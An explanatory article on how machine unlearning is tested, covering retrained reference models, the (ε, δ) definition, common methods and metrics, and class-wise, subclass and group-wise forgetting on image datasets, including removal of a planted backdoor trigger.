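# Class-wise and group-wise forgetting as tests of machine unlearning

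## What machine unlearning is and how it is tested

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Privacy law motivated most of the early work, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask an organisation to erase their data. Unlearning is also useful when a training set turns out to contain wrong labels, outdated records, or examples that an attacker planted.

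*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) points out that deleting a record from a database may keep it out of future models but does not change the models already trained on it, and that outsiders can sometimes extract information about individual training examples from those models. Unlearning therefore has to remove the data's influence on the model. Testing whether it has done so requires some idea of what the model would have been like without the data.

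### The retrained model as reference

The training set, D, is the collection of examples from which a model learned. For an image classifier, each example is a picture with a label. The forget set, D_f, is the part of D whose influence is to be removed, and the retain set, D_r, is the rest of D. Training on D produces the original model, which an unlearning method edits into an unlearned model. Training from scratch on D_r alone produces the retrained model.

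The retrained model serves as the reference because the forget set cannot have influenced it. This has a consequence that often surprises newcomers: a perfectly unlearned model may still label many of the forgotten examples correctly. Take one photograph of a cat out of a training set with thousands of cats, retrain, and the new model will very probably still recognise that photograph as a cat. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain that unlearning in this classic sense removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. (Removing a whole category is a different aim, with a different reference model.)

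For many standard models, retraining is the only way to remove a person's data completely, but Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) note in *Making AI Forget You* that it is often impractical. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and each new deletion request would require another full run. One compromise is to split the training data among several smaller models and retrain only those trained on any of the forget set. This saves little when the forget set is scattered across all of them. For large language models, even a single retraining run for comparison may be infeasible, in which case *Position* (2026) recommends using the strongest reasonable proxy and stating explicitly what it is.

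*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reports two objections to using a retrained model as the reference. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so matching the retrained model's weights does not establish that the forget set has lost its influence. Goel and colleagues argued that matching them isn't necessary either, since retraining with slightly different settings gives different models, and a method may be penalized for failing to match a particular one. Both objections apply mainly to comparing one finished model with another. The formal definition compares procedures instead, although someone still has to choose the training settings.

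### The formal definition

Training involves chance. The starting weights are random, and so is the order in which the examples go in, so two runs on the same data give two slightly different models. Write M_u for the random model that comes out of training on D and then unlearning D_f, and M_r for the random model that comes out of training on D_r. A method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

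Pr(M_u ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M_r ∈ S) + δ, and

Pr(M_r ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M_u ∈ S) + δ.

For any property a model might have, the probability that unlearning produces a model with that property and the probability that retraining does may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a slack of δ. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes ε and δ as multiplicative and additive error margins. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one probability may exceed the other by at most about 10.5%. When both are zero, unlearning and retraining produce identical distributions of models, and the method counts as exact unlearning. The idea comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's record may change the result of a computation. Ginart and colleagues applied it to data deletion, and Neel and colleagues extended it to long sequences of additions and deletions.

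More concretely, ε limits how well an attacker can tell whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining. The attacker can mistake an unlearned model for a retrained one, or the reverse. If ε and δ are small, even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't keep both error rates low. An attacker's error rates can therefore be used to estimate ε. With δ = 0, error rates of 50% in both directions are no better than guessing and give an estimate of zero, while error rates of 10% give log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

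Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, based the scoring of a public competition on this reading. They produced many unlearned and many retrained models, recorded each model's confidence in the correct label for every forget example, and kept whichever attack best distinguished the two groups of models. They used the strongest attack because the failure of a weak one is little evidence that unlearning worked.

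Ordinary unlearning methods do badly against this definition, according to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026). The researchers repeatedly trained models and unlearned part of the data, then tried to work out from the unlearned model alone which candidate examples had been in the forget set. The better the guesses, the higher the lower bound on ε. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a randomly chosen tenth of the training data as candidates, two of the most common methods had lower bounds of about 80. A guarantee that loose is meaningless, since e^80 is more than 10^34. Methods with a mathematical proof behind them had bounds near zero, but the bounds stayed there even when the researchers set the permitted ε as high as 100,000, so the audit can show that a method fails but a low bound doesn't prove that it works.

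### Approximate methods

Most research concerns approximate unlearning, which edits the original model to resemble the retrained one, using a small fraction of the computation that retraining requires. A few families of methods recur.

Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set, in the hope that what the model learned from the forget set fades. Gradient ascent changes the weights at each step to increase the model's error on the forget set. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods in *Deep Unlearn*. They found that gradient ascent consistently did poorly and recommended NegGrad+, a variant that adds ordinary training steps on the retain set. Random relabelling gives the forget examples random labels and trains the model on them.

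Teacher-student methods use the original model as a frozen "teacher" and train a copy, the "student". SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, alternates between pushing the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the forget set and pulling them towards the teacher's on the retain set. Bad Teacher adds a second, untrained teacher with random weights, which the student imitates on the forget set.

Saliency methods edit only part of the network. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures how strongly the error on the forget set responds to each weight and applies random relabelling only to the more responsive half, while training on the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities. A related approach, ℓ1-sparse unlearning, fine-tunes the model with a penalty that drives many weights towards zero. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine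 Unlearning* after finding that approximate methods match retraining more closely when most of the network's weights have been removed.

Two older methods calculate how to change the weights. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set and shifts them accordingly. Fisher forgetting adds noise to each weight, scaled by a measure of how much that weight matters for the retained data.

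### The usual measures

Estimating ε takes many trained models, so most papers rely on five cheaper measures, a set that Jia and colleagues assembled from earlier work:

- Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set examples that the model labels correctly.
- Retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set.
- Test accuracy is the same share for a test set, which holds examples that no model trained on.
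- Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, and the simplest attacks set a threshold on that confidence.
- Running time is how long the unlearning takes. It needs to be well below the time for retraining, or there is no point; the competition cut methods off at roughly a fifth of it.

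None of the first four measures has a fixed ideal value. Jia and colleagues warn that a higher forgetting score is not necessarily better, and that results should be judged by their distance from the retrained model. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning on images, applies this by reporting accuracy and membership inference as differences from the retrained model, with zero as the ideal.

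Fan and colleagues, for example, removed a random 10% of the training images from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives some of their results as percentages, with their forgetting scores converted to forget accuracy.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Forget examples that the attack judged unseen | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
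| Retrained model | 94.76 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 43.29 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.37 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 2.70 | 2.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.31 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 1.70 | 0.13 |
| Random relabelling | 92.39 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 2.64 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 95.81 | 97.74 | 91.59 | 9.84 | 2.36 |
| SalUn | 97.15 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 2.66 |

The retrained model classifies almost 95% of the forget set correctly without having trained on any of it, about the same as its accuracy on the test set. This is expected because both sets contain photographs of the same ten classes that the model was not trained on. Fine-tuning and gradient ascent leave accuracy on the forget set above 99%, so they have removed too little.

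No single column is enough to rank the methods in the table. Random relabelling has the lowest forget accuracy, but averaged over the four measures other than time, it lies 7.15 percentage points from the retrained model, the largest gap of all the methods that Fan and colleagues tried in this test. The attack judged 37% of its forget examples unseen, against 13% for the retrained model, which had never seen them. Random relabelling has therefore made the forgotten photographs look less like training data than new photographs would. SalUn's average gap is 1.15 points. The ℓ1-sparse method comes closest to the retrained model on forget accuracy but loses more than two points on both the retain set and the test set.

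An unusually high error on an example can reveal that somebody asked for its deletion. When the purpose is privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues therefore want the error on the forget set to be only as high as retraining would make it. SCRUB by itself tends to raise the error too far, so they added a step that returns to an earlier saved version of the model. To choose the version without retraining, they measure the error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set and pick the version whose forget error matches it. When the forget set holds harmful biases, they instead want the error on it to be as high as possible.

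A low forget accuracy is also easy to produce. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), a study of models that judge people's engagement from video, observes that an edit can trivially damage predictions on forgotten people without bringing the model closer to the retrained one. Some papers still call for a large drop in forget accuracy. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) does so for forgetting whole classes, where the retrained model has never seen the label and the usual measures have other problems.

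Membership inference results are also easy to misread, because papers report them on two scales. One is the attack's accuracy on an even mixture of forget examples and unseen examples, where 50% is chance. The other, used in the table above, is the share of forget examples that the attack classifies as unseen, and the target is the retrained model's value. A score near 50% on the first scale is reassuring, but *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) cautions that it does not by itself prove that unlearning has succeeded. A stronger attack, U-LiRA, compares the model's output on each example with the outputs of many other models. It needs much more computation, and Cadet and colleagues ran it only on methods that had already withstood the weaker attack.

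Papers use similar names for different measures, so anyone comparing figures across them has to check the formulas first. In the papers by Jia and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, "unlearning accuracy" is 100% minus forget accuracy, so the retrained model in the table scores 5.24. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the same term means forget accuracy itself, so that model would score 94.76. In *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), "forgetting accuracy" is the difference from the retrained model, and smaller is better.

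### Choosing a forget set

The general definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning covers any dataset and any forget set, but an experiment can test only specific ones, and each new forget set requires training a new reference model without those examples. For this reason, Triantafillou and colleagues used a weaker definition in the competition, which holds for one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set. That forget set contained the face images of a subset of users, and the methods had to remove the influence of these images from a model that estimates age.

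Other researchers choose different forget sets. Jia and colleagues name two main options: all the training examples of one class, or a random sample from all classes. *Deep Unlearn* tests 18 methods on forgetting a random tenth of the training data. *MUBox* has six scenarios, including part of one class, a whole class, the examples that the original model fits best, and examples that an attacker has poisoned. A forget set can also consist of examples that share some feature other than their label. The choice of forget set determines the retrained model, and therefore the target that every measure is compared against. So before asking which method works, researchers have to ask which forget sets represent the deletions that people actually want, and whether whole classes and groups with a shared feature are good candidates.

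## Class-wise forgetting

The simplest way to choose a forget set with some meaning is to take a whole class. For a label c, the forget set is

D_f = {(x, y) ∈ D : y = c},

where x is an example and y is its label. To forget several classes at once, replace the single label with a set of labels, C, and take every example with y ∈ C. The retain set holds the examples of all the other classes. Many papers call this test class unlearning.

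CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, both divided equally among ten classes. To test the forgetting of airplanes, researchers put the 5,000 airplane training images into D_f, which leaves 45,000 images of the nine other classes in D_r. The retrained model is trained only on those 45,000. None of them is labelled "airplane", so the model doesn't give that label to any image, and its forget accuracy is 0. When the forget set was instead a random tenth of the training images, also 5,000, the retrained model in the earlier table labelled almost 95% of them correctly.

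### Origins

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) introduced class-wise forgetting to research on deep networks in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. The paper opens with a fable in which the digit 6 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, wants recognition systems to forget it. These systems have already lost their output for the digit 9, so they give a random answer between 0 and 8 when shown a 9. The 6 wonders whether removing the output is enough to make the systems forget a digit.

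"Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net" defines forgetting for any forget set but focuses on forgetting all the data with one label, or part of a class. It tests both kinds of forgetting on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, a dataset assembled for the paper from photographs of ten celebrities. Each class in Lacuna-10 is one person, so forgetting a class means forgetting that person's face.

Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, explicitly assumed that one individual owns all the training data for a class, as may happen in a biometric system. They removed the digit zero from MNIST models, airplanes from CIFAR-10 models, and four of the 40 people in a set of face photographs.

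Methods for removing classes followed quickly. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, applied random relabelling to the whole class, using only wrong labels. Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, introduced UNSIR, which first computes artificial noise that maximises the model's error on the class. Training on this noise damages the model's ability to recognise the class, and a few rounds of training on retained data then restore its performance on the other classes. Li and colleagues' *MUBox* framework lists UNSIR as a specifically class-wise method.

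*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers typically divide unlearning for image classification into two scenarios, class-wise and random forgetting. The privacy argument only partly explains why class-wise forgetting became standard. It fits face recognition, but most of the experiments use datasets like CIFAR-10, where a class such as "airplane" doesn't belong to anyone. Convenience probably matters more. Every classification dataset comes with labels, so selecting a class to forget takes one line of code and no extra annotation, and it is easy to see when accuracy on that class drops from over 90% to zero.

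### Building the test

Two papers that report results for "forgetting a class of CIFAR-10" can describe quite different experiments, because the test involves several design choices. Papers often mention these choices only in passing.

Papers differ in which class they forget. Baumhauer and colleagues used the first class in the dataset for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, forgot five different classes in separate runs and averaged the results. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, averaged over all ten classes of CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 they used ten classes that they describe as randomly selected, although these are the first ten in alphabetical order, from "apple" to "bottle".

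Averaging over classes is safer because classes differ a good deal. In the CIFAR-10 results of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, the original model's accuracy on the class to be forgotten has a standard deviation of 5.45 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for its accuracy on the remaining classes. An average still doesn't show which classes were hard to forget, a problem discussed in a later section.

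The number of forgotten classes also varies. The experiments in *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (2024) remove between one and five classes from FashionMNIST, a ten-class set of clothing images, and between 10 and 50 from CIFAR-100. At the top of both ranges, the forget set is half of the training data. Golatkar and colleagues had assumed that the forget set would be a small part of the data, because otherwise retraining would be better.

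A classifier of this kind has one output unit per class and predicts the class whose unit scores highest. Removing the forgotten class's unit guarantees a forget accuracy of 0. If the unit stays, the retrained model could in principle still predict that class, but training lowers the score of every wrong label, and the forgotten label, "airplane", is wrong for all 45,000 retained images. In the experiments by Golatkar and colleagues, the retrained model got every forget example wrong.

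Baumhauer and colleagues define unlearning as turning a model with k outputs into one with k − |C| outputs, where |C| is the number of forgotten classes. The resulting models must have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on the remaining classes with the smaller output layer. A weaker version of the definition requires only the models' outputs to have the same distribution. In both versions, the unlearned and retrained models need the same number of outputs. Otherwise a property such as "has ten output units" could have probability 1 for one and 0 for the other, and no ε could satisfy the formal definition unless δ were 1.

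Removing only the forgotten class's output unit is a poor way to unlearn. Baumhauer and colleagues tried this as a baseline on 100 CIFAR-10 models, then trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to distinguish their outputs on airplane images from those of 100 models trained without airplane images. The classifier was right about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they also shifted the remaining classes' scores on airplane images to a more natural level, its accuracy fell to about 57%.

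Evaluators also have to decide whether to keep images of the forgotten class in the test set. Golatkar and colleagues kept them. The following table shows their results on CIFAR-10, converted from errors to accuracies in per cent.

| Forget set | Model | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images of one class | Original | 100.0 | 85.6 |
| 100 images of one class | Retrained | 80.7 | 85.4 |
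| The whole class | Original | 100.0 | 85.6 |
| The whole class | Retrained | 0.0 | 78.9 |

Retraining without the class lowers test accuracy by almost seven points because a tenth of the test images belong to the forgotten class, and the model, which has no label for them, gets them all wrong. Its 78.9% comes entirely from the other nine tenths, so its accuracy on the nine remaining classes is 78.9/0.9, or about 87.7%. It has lost no accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep. Comparing this column with a paper that leaves the forgotten class out of the test set would therefore show a difference of nearly nine points that has nothing to do with the unlearning method.

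Reporting the parts separately avoids the problem. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives four accuracies, one each for the training and test images of the retained and forgotten classes. Accuracy on the forgotten class's test images is useful because the retrained model has seen neither these images nor the forget set, so its accuracy on both should be similar. With random forgetting, forget accuracy should roughly match accuracy on the whole test set, but this rule of thumb doesn't hold for class-wise forgetting.

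Finally, the designer decides how much retained data the unlearning method may use. Standard fine-tuning uses all of it. *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2024) uses a small sample from the retained and forgotten classes. The GKT method uses no original retained data and generates artificial substitutes for it. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) allows only the forget set, on the grounds that retained data is often inaccessible for privacy or practical reasons.

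As a middle course, Seo and colleagues gave every method a random sample of retained images equal in number to the forget set. The effect of this rule depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 it provides 5,000 images for nine classes, or about 556 per class. On CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training images, it provides about five per class for the 99 retained classes. One method they tested retrains the last few layers of the network from scratch. Its accuracy on the retained classes was 90.9% on CIFAR-10, close to the retrained model's 92.2%, but only 28.0% on CIFAR-100, where the retrained model reached 71.4%. Seo and colleagues attribute this kind of collapse to the shortage of retained data, and the method might have performed acceptably with full access to the retain set.

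### Where the retrained model puts the missing class

A forget accuracy of 0 means that the retrained model gives every airplane some other label, but it doesn't show which label. The choice of label matters if the unlearned model is to resemble the retrained one.

Seo and colleagues studied the question in reverse by training ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on nine classes of CIFAR-10 and then adding the tenth (trucks, in the dataset's usual order). The nine-class model stands in for the retrained model, and the ten-class model for the original. They projected both models' internal features, the numbers a network computes for an image just before assigning it a label, onto a two-dimensional map.

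Before the network had trained on the tenth class, images of that class were scattered across the regions of the other nine, mostly near the classes they resembled. After training, they formed a separate cluster. Seo and colleagues conclude that unlearning a class should move its images back among the retained classes.

Dimensional alignment measures the effect without relying on two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances. It is close to 1 when the features of the forget set vary along the same main directions as those of the retain set, and lower when they vary along other directions. Averaged over five choices of forgotten class on CIFAR-10, it was 0.34 for the original model and 0.79 for the retrained one. On CIFAR-100, the values were 0.50 and 0.74.

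How widely the images scatter seems to depend on whether the missing class closely resembles another class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained models without automobiles and found that the models classified most automobile images as trucks. They also trained a small classifier to recognise trucks from the model's truck score alone, and it accepted about 90% of automobiles. By the same measure, about 75% of 8s passed as 3s when they removed the digit 8 from MNIST, and about 75% of beavers in CIFAR-100 passed as shrews. Frogs, which have no similarly close match in CIFAR-10, were classified mainly into a few classes.

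Jeon and colleagues describe the retrained model's features for a missing class as dispersed over several clusters, and they take this as a sign that the model can't extract coherent information from those images. The automobile result suggests a less complete loss. A model that reliably misclassifies cars as trucks still extracts a good deal of information from car images, using features it learned from trucks. One would expect this of a reference model that lacks only what the forget set added.

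A digit classifier that has never seen a 9 would tend to label 9s as the digits they resemble, rather than pick labels between 0 and 8 at random. Methods that push a model towards random answers on the forgotten class therefore fail to reproduce the behaviour of a model that never saw it, even when forget accuracy is 0. Some audits check for this difference.

### Advantages and limits

In class-wise forgetting, the forget set is unambiguous and researchers know the target forget accuracy in advance. The target is 0 for any network, so a method that leaves forget accuracy at 40% has failed. When the forget set is random, researchers have to train a new model to learn whether the target is, for example, 95% or 85%.

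The retrained model's results on the other measures can't be predicted in this way. When Seo and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on the retrained model's outputs, the average score for the forgotten class was 0.37 on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100, where 1 would mean that every image looked like training data. The model's accuracy on the retained classes and the labels it gives the forgotten images also depend on the dataset, so a full comparison still requires a retrained model.

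Removing a class also changes the task, which is a more basic limit. Baumhauer and colleagues describe the new task as "the original problem with the classes … removed". The original CIFAR-10 model sorts images into ten classes, while the retrained model sorts them into nine. Someone who asks for their photographs to be deleted usually expects the system to keep working for everyone else, and a class-wise test does not cover that case unless the class consists of that person's data.

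Removing a class also makes it easier to classify the rest, since there are fewer wrong labels to choose from. In the null-space calibration experiments, the unlearned models did better on the remaining classes than the original models. At least part of such a gain may come from having fewer labels, so it is weak evidence that unlearning improved the model.

Forgetting a whole class removes a large and distinctive part of the data, which rules out some otherwise sensible methods. Besides relabelling, Graves and colleagues proposed storing the change that each batch of training images makes to the weights and, on request, subtracting the changes from every batch that contained the data to be deleted. Deleting a single photograph affects few batches. But if one image in ten belongs to the forgotten class, the probability that a random batch of 128 images contains none of them is about 0.9^128,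 or one in 700,000, so the method would undo almost all of the training. Seo and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that prepare a model in advance for deletions, which is that removing a class breaks their assumption that a deletion won't change the distribution of the data much.

Class-wise forgetting does not make sense for a model with only two classes. If a model sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" and every scan with a tumour is removed, the retrained model has only one label to learn and can reach a retain accuracy of 100% by always giving that label. Random relabelling also fails, because the only wrong label for a tumour is "no tumour", so the method would teach the model to miss tumours. Baumhauer and colleagues exclude this case by requiring more than two classes (k > 2). Many models that handle personal data have just two labels, such as those that predict whether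 a borrower will default, and others predict a number and have no classes. A test of forgetting for such models has to select its examples by something other than the label.

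## Group-wise forgetting

The examples in a forget set can share something other than their label. Let g be a function that gives each training example a value, such as the name of the hospital that produced a scan. Group-wise forgetting takes every example with one chosen value, a, as the forget set:

D_f = {(x, y) ∈ D : g(x, y) = a}.

Class-wise forgetting is the special case of group-wise forgetting in which g(x, y) = y, the label. The term "group-wise" is useful for the other cases, where g(x, y) is a subclass, an attribute or a source.

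The formula fits any forget set, because g could be a list of the examples to forget. For "group" to mean anything, g has to describe a property that the examples had before anyone chose the forget set, so a forget set drawn uniformly at random doesn't qualify.

Most group-wise tests leave every label in use. If a tumour classifier forgets all the scans from one hospital, the other hospitals still supply scans with and without tumours, so the retrained model has the same two labels and task. Group-wise forgetting therefore works for two-label models, where class-wise forgetting would leave only one label. Its drawback is that the target forget accuracy isn't known in advance.

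### Kinds of group

A subclass is a finer category inside one label. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists subclass forgetting as one of the three scenarios that most research covers, along with forgetting whole classes and forgetting random subsets. Its example is forgetting sharks in a model that labels them only as "fish".

Images that share a visible attribute, such as glasses or grey hair, usually fall under more than one label. If a model classifies portraits as smiling or not smiling, both labels include people with glasses, so forgetting the portraits with glasses removes some examples from each label.

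A group can also be all the data from one source or domain, such as a website or a photo agency whose licence has expired. If the source can't be identified from the examples, g depends on records made during data collection. The effect of forgetting a source should depend on how much its data differs from the rest. If ten hospitals use the same scanner, a model can learn from nine of them nearly everything it would learn from the tenth.

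Finally, the shared feature can be a trigger that an attacker planted. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, such as a black patch, to some training images and gives them a wrong label. The trained model outputs that label when an image has the patch and behaves normally otherwise. Here g indicates whether the patch is present.

### The CIFAR-20 example

Researchers usually test subclass forgetting on CIFAR-20, which has the same images as CIFAR-100 but coarser labels. Each of its 20 broad labels covers five of the original 100 classes, and each of these subclasses has 500 training images, so a broad label has 2,500.

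Rockets share a broad label with lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors. Forgetting rockets puts their 500 images into D_f and leaves 49,500 in D_r, including the 2,000 images of the other four vehicles. The retrained model therefore still learns the broad label and may give it to a rocket, even though it was trained on none. The target for forget accuracy should be above zero, by an amount that depends on the subclass.

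*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) tested this with two subclasses and two types of network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The method it proposes, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. The table gives forget accuracy in per cent.

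| Forgotten subclass and network | Original | Retrained | Random relabelling | Bad Teacher | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket, ResNet-18 | 79.34 | 10.74 | 0.76 | 6.41 | 2.17 |
| Rocket, ViT | 94.53 | 22.26 | 0.85 | 3.35 | 5.12 |
| Sea, ResNet-18 | 96.27 | 91.47 | 46.78 | 75.13 | 75.35 |
| Sea, ViT | 99.22 | 95.12 | 21.42 | 25.97 | 97.05 |

A target accuracy of zero is somewhat too low for rockets and more than 90 points too low for the sea. This is probably because the sea shares its broad label with clouds, forests, mountains and plains, and a picture of open water under a sky has a lot in common with a picture of a plain. A rocket looks much less like the other classes under its label, such as lawn mowers. *NOVO* (2025), which presents an unlearning method for vision transformers, likewise attributes the remaining accuracy on forgotten subclasses to similar subclasses under the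 same label.

Results for other subclasses fit this explanation. *Remaining-data-free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (2024) reports that a model retrained without lamps labelled 11.31% of them correctly. Lamps share a label with clocks, keyboards, telephones and televisions. In *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024) removed "boy" and "girl" from the broad label "people". Babies, men and women remained, and the retrained model still labelled 88.22% of the boys and girls correctly.

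A target from one study doesn't apply to another. He and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-18 without rockets, and it labelled 3.04% of the forgotten training images correctly. When they left out the sea, it labelled 80.08% correctly. Both figures are lower than those Foster and colleagues reported for the same type of network.

Researchers call it the "Streisand effect" when a model's errors on forgotten examples draw attention to the deletion. Foster and colleagues repeat an example from the work that introduced Bad Teacher, in which a model recognises other aircraft but classifies a Boeing as a mushroom.

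Forget accuracy can also reveal little when the target is high, as it is for the sea images. The original ResNet-18 is less than five points from the retrained one, so a method that did nothing would come closer to the target than random relabelling, which misses it by almost 45 points. Membership inference separates the models better. The attack judged 90.80% of the sea images to be training data for the original model, compared with 52.09% for the retrained model, 4.45% for random relabelling and zero for Bad Teacher. The last two methods therefore made the sea images look much less like training data than retraining without them did.

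Retain accuracy can also hide a failure on the other subclasses of the affected label. When rockets are the forget set, the other four vehicles make up only 4% of the retain set, so a method could lose the ability to recognise all of them and retain accuracy would fall by only about four points. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) therefore reports accuracy on these remaining subclasses separately from accuracy on all other subclasses. It uses the subclass labels only to build the forget and retain sets, and the models learn only the broad labels.

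Researchers can also test subclass forgetting by examining the model's internal features. Seo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a new linear classifier, on the model's frozen features to see whether those features still identify the forgotten subclass. They averaged the results of separate runs in which the forgotten subclass was babies, lamps, mushrooms, rockets or the sea. The probe's accuracy on the forgotten subclass was 60.6% for the original model and 49.2% for the retrained one.

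The original model was trained without subclass labels, yet the probe could identify the subclass from its features about 60% of the time. Retraining without the subclass lowered this by only 11.4 points. Most of the information the probe uses must therefore come from the other images, so an unlearning method does not need to remove it. Fisher forgetting lowered probe accuracy to 40.8%, well below that of the retrained model, and also reduced accuracy on the retained data from 81.7% to 75.7%. Seo and colleagues' method, MUDA, pushes the features of forgotten images back among those of retained ones. It lowered probe accuracy to 48.8% with almost no loss of accuracy on the retained data.

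### Removing a planted trigger

Seo and colleagues also used unlearning to repair CIFAR-10 models after a backdoor attack. The poisoned images were a random subset of the training set, but they all carried the same trigger. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. This rate, averaged over five choices of label, was 99.52% for the original model and 7.41% for a model retrained without the poisoned images. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 91.00% to 92.35%.

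Attack success after unlearning varied widely by method. MUDA reduced it to 8.29%, and SCRUB left it at 57.86%. Fine-tuning reduced it to 11.53% but also lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. Fisher forgetting, which had removed too much in the subclass test, had almost no effect here, with attack success at 99.46%.

In this test, high forget accuracy means that the attack still works, because the poisoned images are recorded with the attacker's labels. Matching the retrained model is a more natural goal here than in the rocket example, because the model's owner wants the attack to stop working, and it hardly works on the retrained model.

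### Group tasks on CIFAR-100 and CelebA

Di, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built two tasks that they call group forgetting in *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*. For the first, they trained a model on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100, then unlearned one of the five subclasses under one label. They left the test set unchanged, whereas in their class-wise tests they removed the forgotten class from it. The model retrained without that subclass mislabelled only 13.33% of the forget set.

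The second task uses a model that classifies people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as smiling or not smiling. The training set contained 8,192 people, and the forget set was every photograph of 82 of them, smiling or not. The group is therefore defined by identity, although CelebA also labels many facial attributes. The retrained model mislabelled 6.74% of the forgotten photographs and 8.22% of the test photographs, so it did about as well on the forgotten people as on the test set.

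The two tasks make very different demands on a method, so a result for "group forgetting" means little without a description of the group. Gradient ascent raised the error on the forgotten CIFAR-100 subclass to 87.93%, more than six times the target. On CelebA, the error ended at 6.00%, less than a percentage point from the target.

Di and colleagues treat group forgetting as a special case of random forgetting, presumably because the retained data still contains every label in both cases. This is misleading about how the forget set is chosen, because a uniform draw of 500 images from CIFAR-100 contains five rockets on average and has almost no chance of containing only rockets.

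They nevertheless single out group forgetting because of its practical importance, for example in classifying facial attributes, and say that biometric data such as identity needs more privacy protection. This is a good argument for the CelebA task but a weaker one for the CIFAR-100 task, because forgetting images of flatfish doesn't protect anyone's privacy.

### Deleting a feature but keeping the examples

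Deleting every example that has a feature is different from deleting the feature itself. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a celebrity's home address that has leaked into thousands of social media posts. Group-wise forgetting would remove all of these posts from the model's training data, while feature unlearning would remove only the address.

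Warnecke and colleagues object to deleting the posts because the model also loses everything else it learned from them, which reduces its accuracy unnecessarily. They also object that deletion is slow. Even when the training data is split among 20 smaller models, changing as few as 150 examples is enough to require retraining all 20.

Feature unlearning also needs a different reference model. Let Z be the set of affected examples and Z̃ the same examples after correction. The reference model trains on

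D′ = (D \ Z) ∪ Z̃,

which has as many examples as D. The simpler of the two methods in the paper changes the weights by

Δ = −τ (Σ ∇ℓ(z̃) − Σ ∇ℓ(z)),

where ℓ is the model's error on an example, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase it fastest, and τ sets the size of the step. The first sum runs over the corrected examples and the second over the originals, so the update tends to reduce the error on the corrected versions and increase it on the old ones. If Z̃ is empty, only the second part remains and the method deletes whole examples.

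Unlearning can also remove a feature from the model altogether, which Warnecke and colleagues call revocation. They set the feature to zero in every example, update the weights, and then remove the corresponding input. This works for models that begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, because a zero input adds nothing to the sum.

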